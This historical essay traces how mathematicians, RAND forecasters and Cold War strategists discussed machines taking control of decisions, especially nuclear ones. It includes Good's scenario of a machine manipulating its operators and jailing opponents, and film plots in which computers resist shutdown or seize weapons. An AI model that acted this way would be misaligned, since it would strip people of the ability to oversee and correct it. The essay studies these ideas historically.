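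In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book based on his 1962 lectures at Yale and at Royaumont in France, Wiener repeated the warning more bluntly. He wrote that a machine that plays for victory will pursue it even if its own side is exterminated, unless the programmers have written survival into the definition of victory. He suspected that the United States and Russia were both considering learning machines for this purpose, though he said only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption.

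Wiener's warning was the most relevant to strategists of those discussed so far, because it concerned delegation, nuclear weapons and war games, all of which they worked on. He also criticised game theory, one of their main tools. Game theory recommends the best move against an opponent who also plays as well as possible, but Wiener pointed out that Nelson had won by acting on what he knew of his opponents' inexperience. A machine that learned from records could imitate Nelson only if it had records of the right kind of war.

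Strategists could have objected, with good reason, that the argument about speed applies to a machine that acts, while a machine that only gives advice leaves people time to read its plan and reject it. Wiener would probably have answered that they might not understand the plan well enough to see what was wrong with it, and that missiles would leave them little time to study it. How much authority a government would give such a machine depended on military institutions, and he had no special knowledge of those.

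### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel (1901–1990), an IBM engineer whose own checkers program had beaten him, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in an article described in its title as a refutation. In its central passage, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, nothing came out of a machine that people had not put in. Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or lesser ones it derived from these by following the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion.

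Samuel may have been right that machines have no will, but Wiener's war machine doesn't need one to attack. It attacks because its programmers specified the rules badly in advance, so an attack scores well. Samuel's wording allows for this failure, because what people specify is not always what they want. The "subsidiary" intentions are a further problem, because a programmer who doesn't know which lesser aims a machine will derive cannot check them beforehand. Samuel himself had not chosen the weights that his program used to beat him.

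Samuel's refutation works better against the comparison with slaves and Wiener's references to Butler, because a machine would need interests of its own to dominate its masters as a clever slave might. Samuel was also right that people, not the computer, are responsible. If a bad instruction causes a disaster, the remedy is a better instruction. Wiener would have agreed, but he doubted that people would discover the mistake in time.

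In a paper written in 1952, Wiener had made almost the same point as Samuel, saying that the dangers of the machine came from human stupidity and shortcomings, not from "an independent will". Samuel (1981) quoted this remark with approval in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a set of comments on that paper. He contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article, in which he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and accused people who shared Wiener's later view of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet in 1960 Wiener still traced the danger to human mistakes, and added that machines that learn quickly make such mistakes harder to catch.

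In a draft of the same comments, Samuel wrote that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". No machine had started a war by 1981, and computers had done a great deal of good. But Wiener's warning concerned what might happen if a government trained a machine on a faulty war game and gave it control of the weapons, and no government is known to have done that.

Samuel kept repeating his more reassuring view. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an article for social scientists, he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Not all his colleagues accepted his reasoning, including Marvin Minsky, who helped to found artificial intelligence research at MIT. In a 1967 essay, *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, Minsky discussed the claim that a computer can do only what it is told. He thought it true in one sense and "absolutely false in another", and remarked that people had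 once said the same of the Devil, who they believed could only appear to be creative. One of his examples was Samuel's checkers player.

Popular writers often treated the dispute as folklore or a joke. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck 1964), an article in the business magazine Fortune, introduced the fear of computers with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and "the bombastic pages of today's science-fiction magazines". Hong reprints a 1961 comic verse by Felicia Lamport in which scientists fear that thinking machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners".

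### Good's intelligence explosion

In a 1949 lecture, von Neumann argued that simple automata can only build automata simpler than themselves, but that above a certain level of complexity the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing more capable ones. He was discussing a theory of reproduction and did not say what would happen to people. Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British statistician who described how machines might far surpass people, applied a similar idea to intelligence in 1959. As lukeprog quotes him, he expected either a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

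The version that later writers cite, among them the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, comes from Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". It has three premises, the last of which Good did not state separately:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
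3. Those machines would in turn be better designers, and the improvements would continue without shrinking away or taking ever longer.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

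Critics mostly attack the third premise. The first is a definition, and the second follows easily from it. If people could build the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better machines than they can, it should be able to improve on itself. But improvements can continue forever without causing an explosion. If the first improvement is worth one unit and each later one is worth half the one before, the total never reaches two. The total grows without limit if each improvement is at least as large as the last. Even then, there is no explosion if each improvement takes much longer than the one before, perhaps because the machines have to carry out slow experiments or build new factories.

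In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out a more formal version of the argument and identified a crucial assumption, that an increase in intelligence produces a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. The software engineer François Chollet objected in 2017 that science tends to get harder as it advances, so that more researchers and better tools produce roughly steady progress. His examples come from human science, and machines might not follow the same pattern. The evidence makes Good's "unquestionably" too strong, but it does not rule out an explosion, and machines could still overtake people through steady progress.

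Good's proviso that the machine be docile deserves as much attention as the intelligence explosion. He hoped the machine would tell people how to control it, but they could trust its advice only if it was already on their side. They would therefore have to solve at least part of the control problem before building it. The machine's successors would also have to remain docile, although people would understand each one less well than the one before.

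Good offered the paper only partly as a warning. He opened it by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought one would more likely than not appear before the end of the twentieth century. He found it curious that people so rarely discussed an intelligence explosion outside science fiction, and suggested that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

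In 1970 Good was more worried about control. In another passage that lukeprog quotes, he explained why people might not be able to switch off such a machine. It could recommend its own operators, suggest high pay for them and choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, or even imprisoned. This filled the gap in Turing's argument by showing how a cleverer machine could gain control through ordinary advice. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. He also proposed an association to study the problem and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

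### War scientists, but not strategists

None of these warnings came from a strategist. Turing, Wiener and Good were mathematicians, and Dubarle was a friar. Their main critics were a surgeon, a philosopher and an engineer. Von Neumann came closest to being an exception, because he advised the US government on missiles and consulted for RAND, but he did not connect that work with his theory of automata.

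Most of the scientists had nevertheless done important war work. Wiener had studied gunnery, and Samuel had developed radar components. Good joined Turing's codebreaking section at Bletchley Park in 1941 and later worked under Newman on messages between German commanders, whose cipher the British broke with the help of an electronic machine, Colossus. He spent most of the 1950s at GCHQ, the peacetime codebreaking agency. The British government kept the wartime codebreaking secret until the 1970s, so most people who heard Turing in 1951 or read Good in 1965 did not know that the two men had used machines to help win the war.

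Meanwhile, the armed forces were paying for research on machines that learn. Hong notes that the US Navy funded the Perceptron, an early neural network from 1958 that is named in the title of Good's 1959 paper. The Navy hoped that computers that could learn would help it manage increasingly complex operations.

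## Cold War strategists and thinking machines, 1945 to 1991

The civilians who advised the armed forces were freer to speculate than the officers who funded learning machines. At the RAND Corporation, the civilian advisers' work included guessing what the world would look like in fifty years. In 1963, experts in a RAND forecast considered whether computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The questions mailed to them also covered nuclear war and future weapons.

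### The RAND survey of 1964

Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at RAND, had helped to devise the Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) states that he and Theodore Gordon, who worked for Douglas Aircraft, approached about 150 people and that 82 replied. Of these, 42 worked for RAND or advised it. More than half were engineers, physical scientists or mathematicians, and only one was a military officer. The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part.

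Gordon and Helmer divided the experts into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The experts first suggested developments, then estimated how likely each one was in various periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each expert gave a development an even chance of happening, and took the median year as the panel's forecast. In the later rounds, the panels saw where they agreed, and Gordon and Helmer asked dissenters for their reasons and reworded items that seemed unclear.

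The item about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth went to both the science and automation panels. The science panel agreed that this would not happen for decades, if ever, and dropped the item. The automation panel was divided, and at least a quarter of its members answered "never". Gordon and Helmer therefore replaced the item with one about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. They later explained that "understand" meant only answering questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The panel's median forecast was 1995 in the third round and 1990 in the fourth, when half the answers fell between 1984 and 2000.

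Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how better wording produces agreement, but the new wording also changed the question. The first version asked whether people would lose their place as the most intelligent beings on earth. The second asked about a machine with an IQ of 150, which people could own and use like any other computer. The original question was dropped because the experts could not put a date on it and the method needed dates; there is no sign that anyone at RAND found it embarrassing. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their reliance on medians might count unduly against "the far-out predictor", who could turn out to be right.

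The war panel put the chance of another major war at 10 per cent within ten years and 20 per cent within 25 years. Gordon and Helmer called the 25-year figure "clearly intolerable". The panel expected such a war to grow out of a political crisis or a smaller war, and attributed only 11 per cent of the risk to inadvertence. Its members made 42 proposals for preventing war, from a world police force to war games that American and Soviet planners would play together, but none concerned intelligent machines. The weapons panel came a little closer, with an "automated tactical capability" of battlefield computers and robot sentries.

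Neither panel used the automation panel's dates. Gordon and Helmer made the connection themselves when they listed other panels' forecasts that might have military uses.

| Forecast by the automation panel | Median date | Middle half of answers | Military use suggested by Gordon and Helmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Complete tracking by the Air Defense Command |
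| Widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Buying equipment; help in directing combat |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | None |
| Direct link between a brain and a computer | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Space combat; tactical decisions |

The panelists found military uses for trained apes and for gravity control, which the science panel did not expect until 2063, but none for intelligent machines. This looks like an oversight. The war panel's omission is easier to excuse, because its questions covered the next 10 and 25 years from 1963, and so stopped at 1988, just before intelligent machines were expected. The weapons panel looked only about ten years ahead on average.

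Gordon and Helmer ended their discussion of the forecasts with warnings about war, the unequal distribution of resources, automation and the control of human heredity. They thought automation might leave only the ablest people with work and make most of the population "economically useless", but they did not doubt that the ablest would still run the economy.

RAND played down the forecasts. Brownlee Haydon, an assistant to its president, retold them to an audience in Detroit. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he said that the study had tested a method and that the predictions were "merely an interesting by-product". The dangers he discussed were overpopulation and pollution. Yet Gordon and Helmer's reading list included Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which argued in a chapter called "The Obsolescence of Man" that machines would succeed the human race and that people should not mind very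 much.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

Herman Kahn (1922–1983), a physicist by training, was the most famous RAND strategist when he left to found the Hudson Institute in 1961. He and his Hudson colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. They thought that by 2000 computers would probably "match, simulate, or surpass some of man's most 'human-like' intellectual abilities", perhaps including some creative ones. If computers turned out to be unable to do this, they added, that would be one of the most important discoveries of the century.

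Kahn and Wiener's prediction was bolder than most strategists', but their lists of innovations are more cautious. They included robots "slaved" to humans among a hundred developments they considered very likely by 2000. "Slaved" is an engineer's term for a device that follows its operator's movements, so these robots could not disobey. They put "true" artificial intelligence in a second list, of important but less likely possibilities. The lists are compatible with the prediction, since a computer might surpass people at some tasks without having general intelligence.

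The book also has a chapter on how nuclear wars might begin. It covers crises that rival governments get into and misjudge, and it makes no use of the forecast about computers. Kahn was the person best placed to combine the two subjects, because he had already written about a computer in control of a weapon.

A shorter version of the book's argument appeared in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The issue presented the work of the academy's Commission on the Year 2000. Several other contributors studied war and foreign policy, among them Samuel Huntington and Fred Iklé. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission, wrote in his introduction that simulation, mathematical planning and similar techniques would combine with computers to become "the new tools of decision-making". He complained that the press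 cared too much about gadgets and too little about social arrangements.

Other writers of the time also called computers tools or partners. Helmer, who ran the survey, wrote in *The Future of Science* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) that he expected people and machines to grow "increasingly symbiotic" and hoped this would help solve social and political problems. In *The Computer in Your Future*, the RAND computer engineer Willis Ware (1967) wrote about jobs. He expected computers to move whole blocks of work from one industry to another and force people to retrain throughout their lives. Thomas (1965), in the popular book *Computers*, dismissed the fear that computers might usurp human decisions as a "science-fiction fallacy". She was reassuring general readers, so her remark is better evidence of how familiar the fear had become than of what strategists thought about it.

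In 1973, Oscar Firschein and three colleagues, from the defence contractor Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, ran a Delphi survey of specialists in artificial intelligence. They asked when future products, such as industrial robots and programs for medical diagnosis, would arrive and how much they would matter to society. Asking about products steered the answers towards things a customer might order.

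Donald Michie, who had worked at Bletchley Park with Turing and Good, put the question more directly. In a paper in *Nature* the same year, he reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists on several subjects, including the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few thought a takeover overwhelmingly likely. No comparable poll of strategists is known. Michie's result weakens the claim that strategists ignored the subject because every expert considered it absurd, although a strategist could fairly have replied that the experts were split and that none of them expected trouble soon.

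### Operators and air defence

Long before these forecasts, the military had to decide how much to leave to a computer. In September 1948 engineers on Whirlwind, a computer project at MIT, completed a *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers*. They proposed an initial four-year investigation costing 65 million dollars. They defined a computer partly by its ability to perform "choice operations" as well as arithmetic. These operations switched between possible steps in a calculation, which a machine could do thousands of times a second, and did not imply that it had preferences.

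Whirlwind led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air-defence network that the US Air Force began to operate in 1958. Radar stations sent their readings by telephone line to large computers, which turned them into tracks on screens. Operators selected tracks with light guns, and officers decided whether an aircraft was hostile and which weapon to send. The computer then calculated the course and could steer a piloted fighter towards its target through the autopilot.

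The "semi-automatic" in the name was accurate because people decided whether to attack and the machine then made many of the smaller decisions. But the officers saw only what the computer showed them. If it drew a false track, they needed another source to discover the error.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked on SAGE, looked further ahead in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to be able to do much military thinking on their own by about 1980. Licklider thought this left perhaps fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, though he allowed that it might be ten or five hundred. He expected those years to be the most exciting in human intellectual history. He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he saw no threat in this. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency,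 ARPA, put him in charge of its work on computing and command.

Two stories from the years before SAGE describe what he left out. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", an inventor builds helpful humanoids because a war fought with his earlier discovery has destroyed his planet. He wants to protect people from themselves, but the protection is so thorough that even he can't get near the machines to change their instructions. Williamson later said the story came out of his feelings about the atomic bomb and other well-meant inventions.

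Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) is closer to the strategists' work. The Soviet Union is winning a nuclear war against United Nations forces until the Americans build small bladed robots called claws. Automatic underground factories make the claws and begin to improve them without human help. The new models look like a wounded soldier or a lost child so that troops will let them into their bunkers, and they kill people from both armies. By the end, the machines are also making weapons to use on one another. Dick's generals give up control by letting the factories design the weapons as well as build them, because they are losing the war. Campbell had used a military emergency in the same way in 1932, but his machines stayed loyal.

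### The Doomsday Machine

Strategists at RAND preferred to study machines that broke down and people who disobeyed. In 1958 Iklé and two colleagues wrote a RAND report on the risk of a nuclear weapon going off by accident or without authorization. They considered mechanical faults, mistakes and deranged servicemen, and recommended safeguards such as locks that a single person could not open. Studies like this one helped make accidental war a respectable subject. The strategists assumed that an official with proper authority would always want the weapon to stay safe until he ordered otherwise, and that the task was to make the equipment and the crews obey him.

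In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn considered equipment that followed its instructions too reliably. He imagined a device, buried deep underground and connected to a computer, that could destroy all human life. The computer would be linked to sensors across the United States and would set off the device if they detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil. Kahn called this the Doomsday Machine and thought the United States might be able to build one within about ten years.

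He then judged it by the qualities that a deterrent ought to have. It was frightening, hard for an enemy to doubt, and would probably be cheap compared with the bomber fleet. Strategists had long struggled to make the threat of retaliation credible, since an American president might hesitate to avenge one city if that meant losing all the others. The machine solved this problem by having a computer retaliate without a human decision.

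Kahn rejected the Doomsday Machine because no deterrent is perfectly reliable, and if this one failed, it would kill everybody with no chance for a human to intervene. He reported that officials and scientists who heard about the machine disliked it as much as he did. He used their reaction to criticise existing policy, since a plan to answer any Soviet attack with every available weapon had some of the same faults.

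This passage meets the test for a real discussion of takeover under another name. Kahn described a machine that acts when its owners no longer want it to, and he concluded that they could not stop it. But the machine does not learn or have goals. Norbert Wiener had warned in the same year about a machine that finds its own way to win a war game. Kahn's analysis does not cover that case, because the owners of a Doomsday Machine know exactly what will set it off.

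Stanley Kubrick read Kahn's book while preparing *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, which has secretly built a Doomsday Machine that nobody can switch off. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that the machine is meant to rule out human meddling, then shouts that a secret deterrent is useless. RAND strategists could have made either argument. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel and 1964 film, a faulty component sends an attack order to a group of bombers. The crews follow their training and ignore voices telling them to turn back, because the enemy might be imitating those voices.

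The Air Force took such stories seriously enough to respond. *Dr. Strangelove* opens with a notice that the Air Force says its safeguards would prevent the events shown, and *Fail-Safe* closes with a similar one. The Air Force also made a documentary to show that the president firmly controlled its bombers, but never released it publicly. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, had discussed *Red Alert*, the novel on which *Dr. Strangelove* was based, in a 1960 article on accidental war. He credited the book with making officials see the value of a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963. Direct communication was a sensible remedy for the danger that concerned them, which was that a false order or a misunderstanding would start a war.

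In *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the former British naval officer D. F. Jones, the American president gives a computer control of his missiles because it will be calmer than any human commander. The computer is sealed against attack, which also keeps its owners out. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, and the two demand a direct line to each other. When the governments cut the link, the computers fire missiles until it is restored. The merged machine then announces that it will rule the world and abolish war. Jones started from Kahn's problem of a commander who might hesitate, and gave the computer the ability to bargain. The novel was made into a film in 1970.

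HAL, the computer in Kubrick and Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of a spaceship's crew before the surviving astronaut disconnects it. Clarke's novel explains that HAL had orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew and could not reconcile those orders with its duty to report accurately. Good and Minsky both advised the production. HAL became the best-known dangerous computer of the period, although it controls only one ship.

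### False alarms and WarGames

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no sign of an attack. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty chip worth less than a dollar made the displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

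Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had taken part in the Commission on the Year 2000, was President Carter's national security adviser during one of these alarms. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that an aide telephoned Brzezinski in the middle of the night to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to wake Carter when the aide called again to say the attack was not real.

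Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the three false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee and reported in October 1980. They found serious faults in the computers, but concluded that the system as a whole had worked because people had correctly judged the false information. That conclusion is fair for these alarms, but it depends on people having had other sensors to check and a few minutes to check them.

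Paul Bracken, a political scientist who had worked at the Hudson Institute, argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that warning systems and weapons had become so closely connected that alerts on each side could set off further alerts on the other until leaders could no longer slow the process. He compared it with the mobilisations of 1914. In his account, leaders lose control because they rely on a system too large and fast for them to understand, not because machines have intentions or officials hand over authority. This is a strategist's description of losing control through dependence, though he confined it to a crisis lasting hours or days.

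*WarGames* reached American cinemas in June 1983. In the film, a test shows that many missile crews will not turn their keys when ordered to, so officials replace them with a computer that has spent years simulating nuclear war. A teenager breaks into it by telephone, thinking he has found a games company, and starts a game that the computer goes on playing with real missiles. It stops only after simulating every possible war and finding that nobody wins. The film's writers had asked Willis Ware whether an outsider could get into NORAD's computers. He said it was possible, because somebody always wants to be able to work from outside.

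According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on the weekend of its release. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms control, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and gave the National Security Agency a leading role.

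The link between the film and the directive is better documented than any effect of the invasion stories on Victorian policy. Kaplan also shows that specialists already understood the problem when the film gave the president a reason to ask about it. Ware had been warning the government about shared computers since 1967.

The directive deals with intruders and eavesdroppers, and does not mention computers that control weapons. Congress also treated *WarGames* as a film about intruders. In September 1983 a House subcommittee on computer security watched a few minutes of it at the start of a hearing, and a 1984 House report called its depiction of a home computer dialling into other machines realistic. Officers at NORAD told reporters that people, not computers, made the decisions there. They were right, but the film's premise was that a machine had taken over that job. Officials acted on the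 human trespasser, for whom they had laws and agencies, rather than on the machine.

### Machines near the trigger

In the same year, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, formerly ARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme expected to cost about 600 million dollars over five years. DARPA wanted to build a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It argued that fighting had become so fast and so full of information that people needed machines able to reason about unexpected events.

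In 1984 a new group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected that such programs handled unexpected events worst. Its members feared that commanders under pressure would come to trust a machine that nobody could test in a real war. They were worried about unreliability and did not predict that the machines would become too clever. For the time being, the results supported their view. The Army's vehicle got as far as following a road slowly, and DARPA gave up the project before the end of the decade. One success of the programme was software that helped schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1991, which left every important decision to people.

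In April 1984, senators examining the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles, asked who would decide to use it. Officials explained that a defence against rising missiles might have only seconds to act, too little time to consult the president. Senator Paul Tsongas jokingly suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president because he would always be on line. The joke raised the question of whether a president who delegates a decision has still made it, and the officials had no settled answer.

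Soviet engineers built a system, Perimeter, that resembled the machine in Kubrick's film. It went on duty in January 1985 and was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, the designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Instead, leaders had to switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles.

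Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter, defended it as a safeguard. He argued that leaders who knew retaliation was certain would not have to launch their missiles in response to a radar warning that might be false. If he was right, handing part of the decision to a machine made accidental war less likely. His argument fails if the officers in the bunker would have treated the sensor signals as an order, and nobody can know whether they would have. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter anyone, and Western analysts learned how it worked only in the early 1990s.

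James Cameron's *The Terminator* appeared in October 1984, a few weeks after Reagan's directive. In the film, a soldier from the future explains that the military trusted a new network of defence computers to run everything, and that the network came to see all people as a threat and started a nuclear war to destroy them. The 1991 sequel adds that the network, Skynet, had first replaced bomber crews and that it attacked when its operators tried to switch it off. No record from these years shows that an official changed a policy because of *The Terminator*.

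### The routes strategists considered

Strategists did discuss delegating decisions to machines. Kahn analysed it openly, the designers of SAGE and Perimeter settled in practice how far it should go, and senators debated it in public. Almost all of them feared a faulty or overly rigid machine, and their remedy was to require a person to approve the final step. In the fiction of Dick and Jones and in *WarGames*, officials first remove that person for reasons strategists had given, such as speed and the fear that a person would hesitate. Some of the films then made the machine cunning, which let strategists dismiss them, but removing the person did not require a cunning machine.

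The Cold War strategists touched on dependence on machines without naming it. Gordon and Helmer worried that automation would leave people with nothing to do, and Bracken worried that leaders' own warning systems would drive their decisions. None of them described, as Forster and Williamson had, a society that had lost the ability to direct its machines in peacetime.

Cold War strategists left the idea of a machine revolt almost entirely to films. This was reasonable, because the programs of the time had trouble following a road and could not have planned a war against their owners.

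The RAND experts were asked about machine succession in a numbered item on a questionnaire. One panel predicted that it was decades away, and for the other panel Gordon and Helmer rewrote the item as an intelligence test. Licklider accepted a version of the idea and later ran a Pentagon research office. The RAND report did not present the case for succession, so readers who wanted it had to find Clarke in the reading list.

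## Why takeover stayed outside security analysis

Between 1991 and 2009 an artist, a mathematician, a software engineer, a retired army officer, a former Pentagon official and a think-tank analyst each warned that machines might take important decisions away from people. The last three worked on security, so strategists could not overlook them as easily as they had overlooked Eliot or Good. Their warnings are therefore a good test of explanations for why strategists did not study machine takeover.

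### Six warnings, 1991 to 2009

In *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), Manuel De Landa, a Mexican-born artist and programmer in New York, imagined a robot historian writing about the origins of its own kind. The historian would see people as insects that had pollinated the machines until the machines could reproduce alone. Butler's professor had similarly compared workmen to the bee that serves the clover. Most of the book, though, is about real armies. De Landa thought the line between computers that advise and computers that act was disappearing. One of his examples came from RAND, where human players in nuclear war games were so reluctant to use their weapons that researchers replaced them with two programs, Sam and Ivan.

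De Landa borrowed his vocabulary from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, and his readers were mostly philosophers, artists and media scholars. Antoine Bousquet, who teaches international relations, drew on him in *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, but that book did not appear until 2009.

At a symposium co-sponsored by NASA in March 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He called this event the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge started from Good's intelligence explosion and added an argument about rivalry. Even if every government understood and feared the danger, he wrote, the work would continue, because a country that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody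 else got it first. Butler's Erewhon, hidden behind mountains, had no such rivals. Strategists had studied arms races for decades, but the people who took up Vinge's argument were programmers, science fiction readers and futurists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

A conversation with Kurzweil alarmed Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which Wired published in April 2000, Joy wrote that he thought robots, engineered organisms and machines built from single molecules were more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because they could copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials or large factories. He quoted a passage about people who depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide", then revealed that it came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.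 Joy wanted scientists to give up some lines of research, with inspections like those in arms control treaties.

The public argument over Joy's essay focused largely on nanotechnology, and it probably explains a clause in the nanotechnology act that the US Congress passed in 2003. The clause requires officials to consider societal concerns, including the development of "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It applied to a civilian research programme and had no visible effect on defence planning.

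*Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001) brought the subject into *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. *About the Contributors*, from another publication, describes Thomas Adams as a retired lieutenant colonel who had served from Vietnam to Bosnia and held a doctorate in political science. Adams argued that weapons already in development would be so fast, small and numerous that people could not direct a battle between them. Machines could end up in charge without anyone deciding to put them there, because each side would automate one task after another to keep up with its enemy, and the flow of data would become too great for a person to intervene usefully.

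Adams insisted that this was "not a consideration for the remote science-fiction future". The remark appears in a news report that I. M. Esperto copied to an internet forum for pilots. The report then describes President George W. Bush's hope that constant surveillance from air and space, much the same technology Adams had in mind, would revolutionise warfare.

*Doomed to Fail* (Gentry 2002) attacked America's "blind faith in military technology" in *Parameters* a year after Adams's article first appeared there. The philosopher Robert Sparrow cited Adams in a 2007 article on who would be responsible for a robot's war crimes, and *Parameters* reprinted Adams's article in 2011. Strategists therefore did discuss delegation to machines, and Adams doubted that people could regain control. But he thought they would lose it because they could not keep up with their weapons. His machines have no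 purposes of their own and do not resist their owners.

Fred Iklé studied accidental nuclear explosions at RAND and later served as under secretary of defense for policy under Reagan. His *Annihilation from Within* (2006) argued that science was advancing faster than political institutions could adapt, and that a small group might use a smuggled nuclear weapon to destroy a government and seize power. He also considered what might happen if advances in computing and brain science produced a superhuman intelligence. Five years after the attacks of September 2001, readers understandably paid more attention to the smuggled bomb.

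P. W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, interviewed soldiers, engineers and science fiction writers for *Wired for War* (2009). When he asked what would be left for people to do as robots improved, military men and specialists tended to change the subject or insist that a human would always stay "in the loop". Singer included a chapter on robot revolt, and in an article for Slate he listed the conditions for one. The machines would have to fuel, repair and reproduce themselves. They would need more intelligence than people but no empathy, along with a will to survive and to control their surroundings. People would also have to have no useful way to override them.

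No machine came close to meeting Singer's conditions in 2009, so they were a good reason not to plan for a revolt. But they have little bearing on other ways of losing control. In Adams's scenario, people lose control to weapons that cannot reproduce and do not want anything. *Wired for War* appeared on official military reading lists and became a standard work on drones, which were already flying over Afghanistan and Pakistan. Iklé and Singer easily found readers in the security field, but those readers mainly took up the parts of both books about human enemies and existing weapons.

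### Zweibelson's diagnosis

Zweibelson, a retired US Army officer, was working at US Space Command when he published his two 2023 articles. He blamed the lack of debate on ridicule, short planning horizons and a theory of war in which only humans make decisions.

Zweibelson's best example of ridicule comes from a Space Command conference on 5 May 2022. Asked what kept him up at night, Adam Cutler, a designer at IBM, told a story about two Facebook chatbots whose programmers shut them down because they had developed their own language. According to Zweibelson, Cutler was serious, but the audience laughed. The incident is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question invites a joke and, as Zweibelson admits, the story may be overblown. Cutler had also told military audiences many times that fears of robot overlords were exaggerated, so officers who laughed at the idea of a takeover could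 have been following his advice.

Zweibelson argues that a change expected in several decades cannot compete with Ukraine or Taiwan for military planners' attention. He adds that armed forces prefer to improve the methods of the last war, and recalls that in 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland, the US Army was still defending horse cavalry. But armed forces do sometimes plan decades ahead. The US Navy designs aircraft carriers to serve for fifty years, so some of its officers have to imagine the 2060s. Those officers have a ship to build and a budget to defend, while no office had a comparable reason to think about machines taking control.

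The cavalry example also has a selection problem. Zweibelson mentions a 1903 New York Times article that put the flying machine millions of years in the future, a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew. Such mistakes are easy to collect, but to learn whether armed forces are too sceptical, he would also have to count the inventions they rightly ignored and the expensive ones they believed in that never worked.

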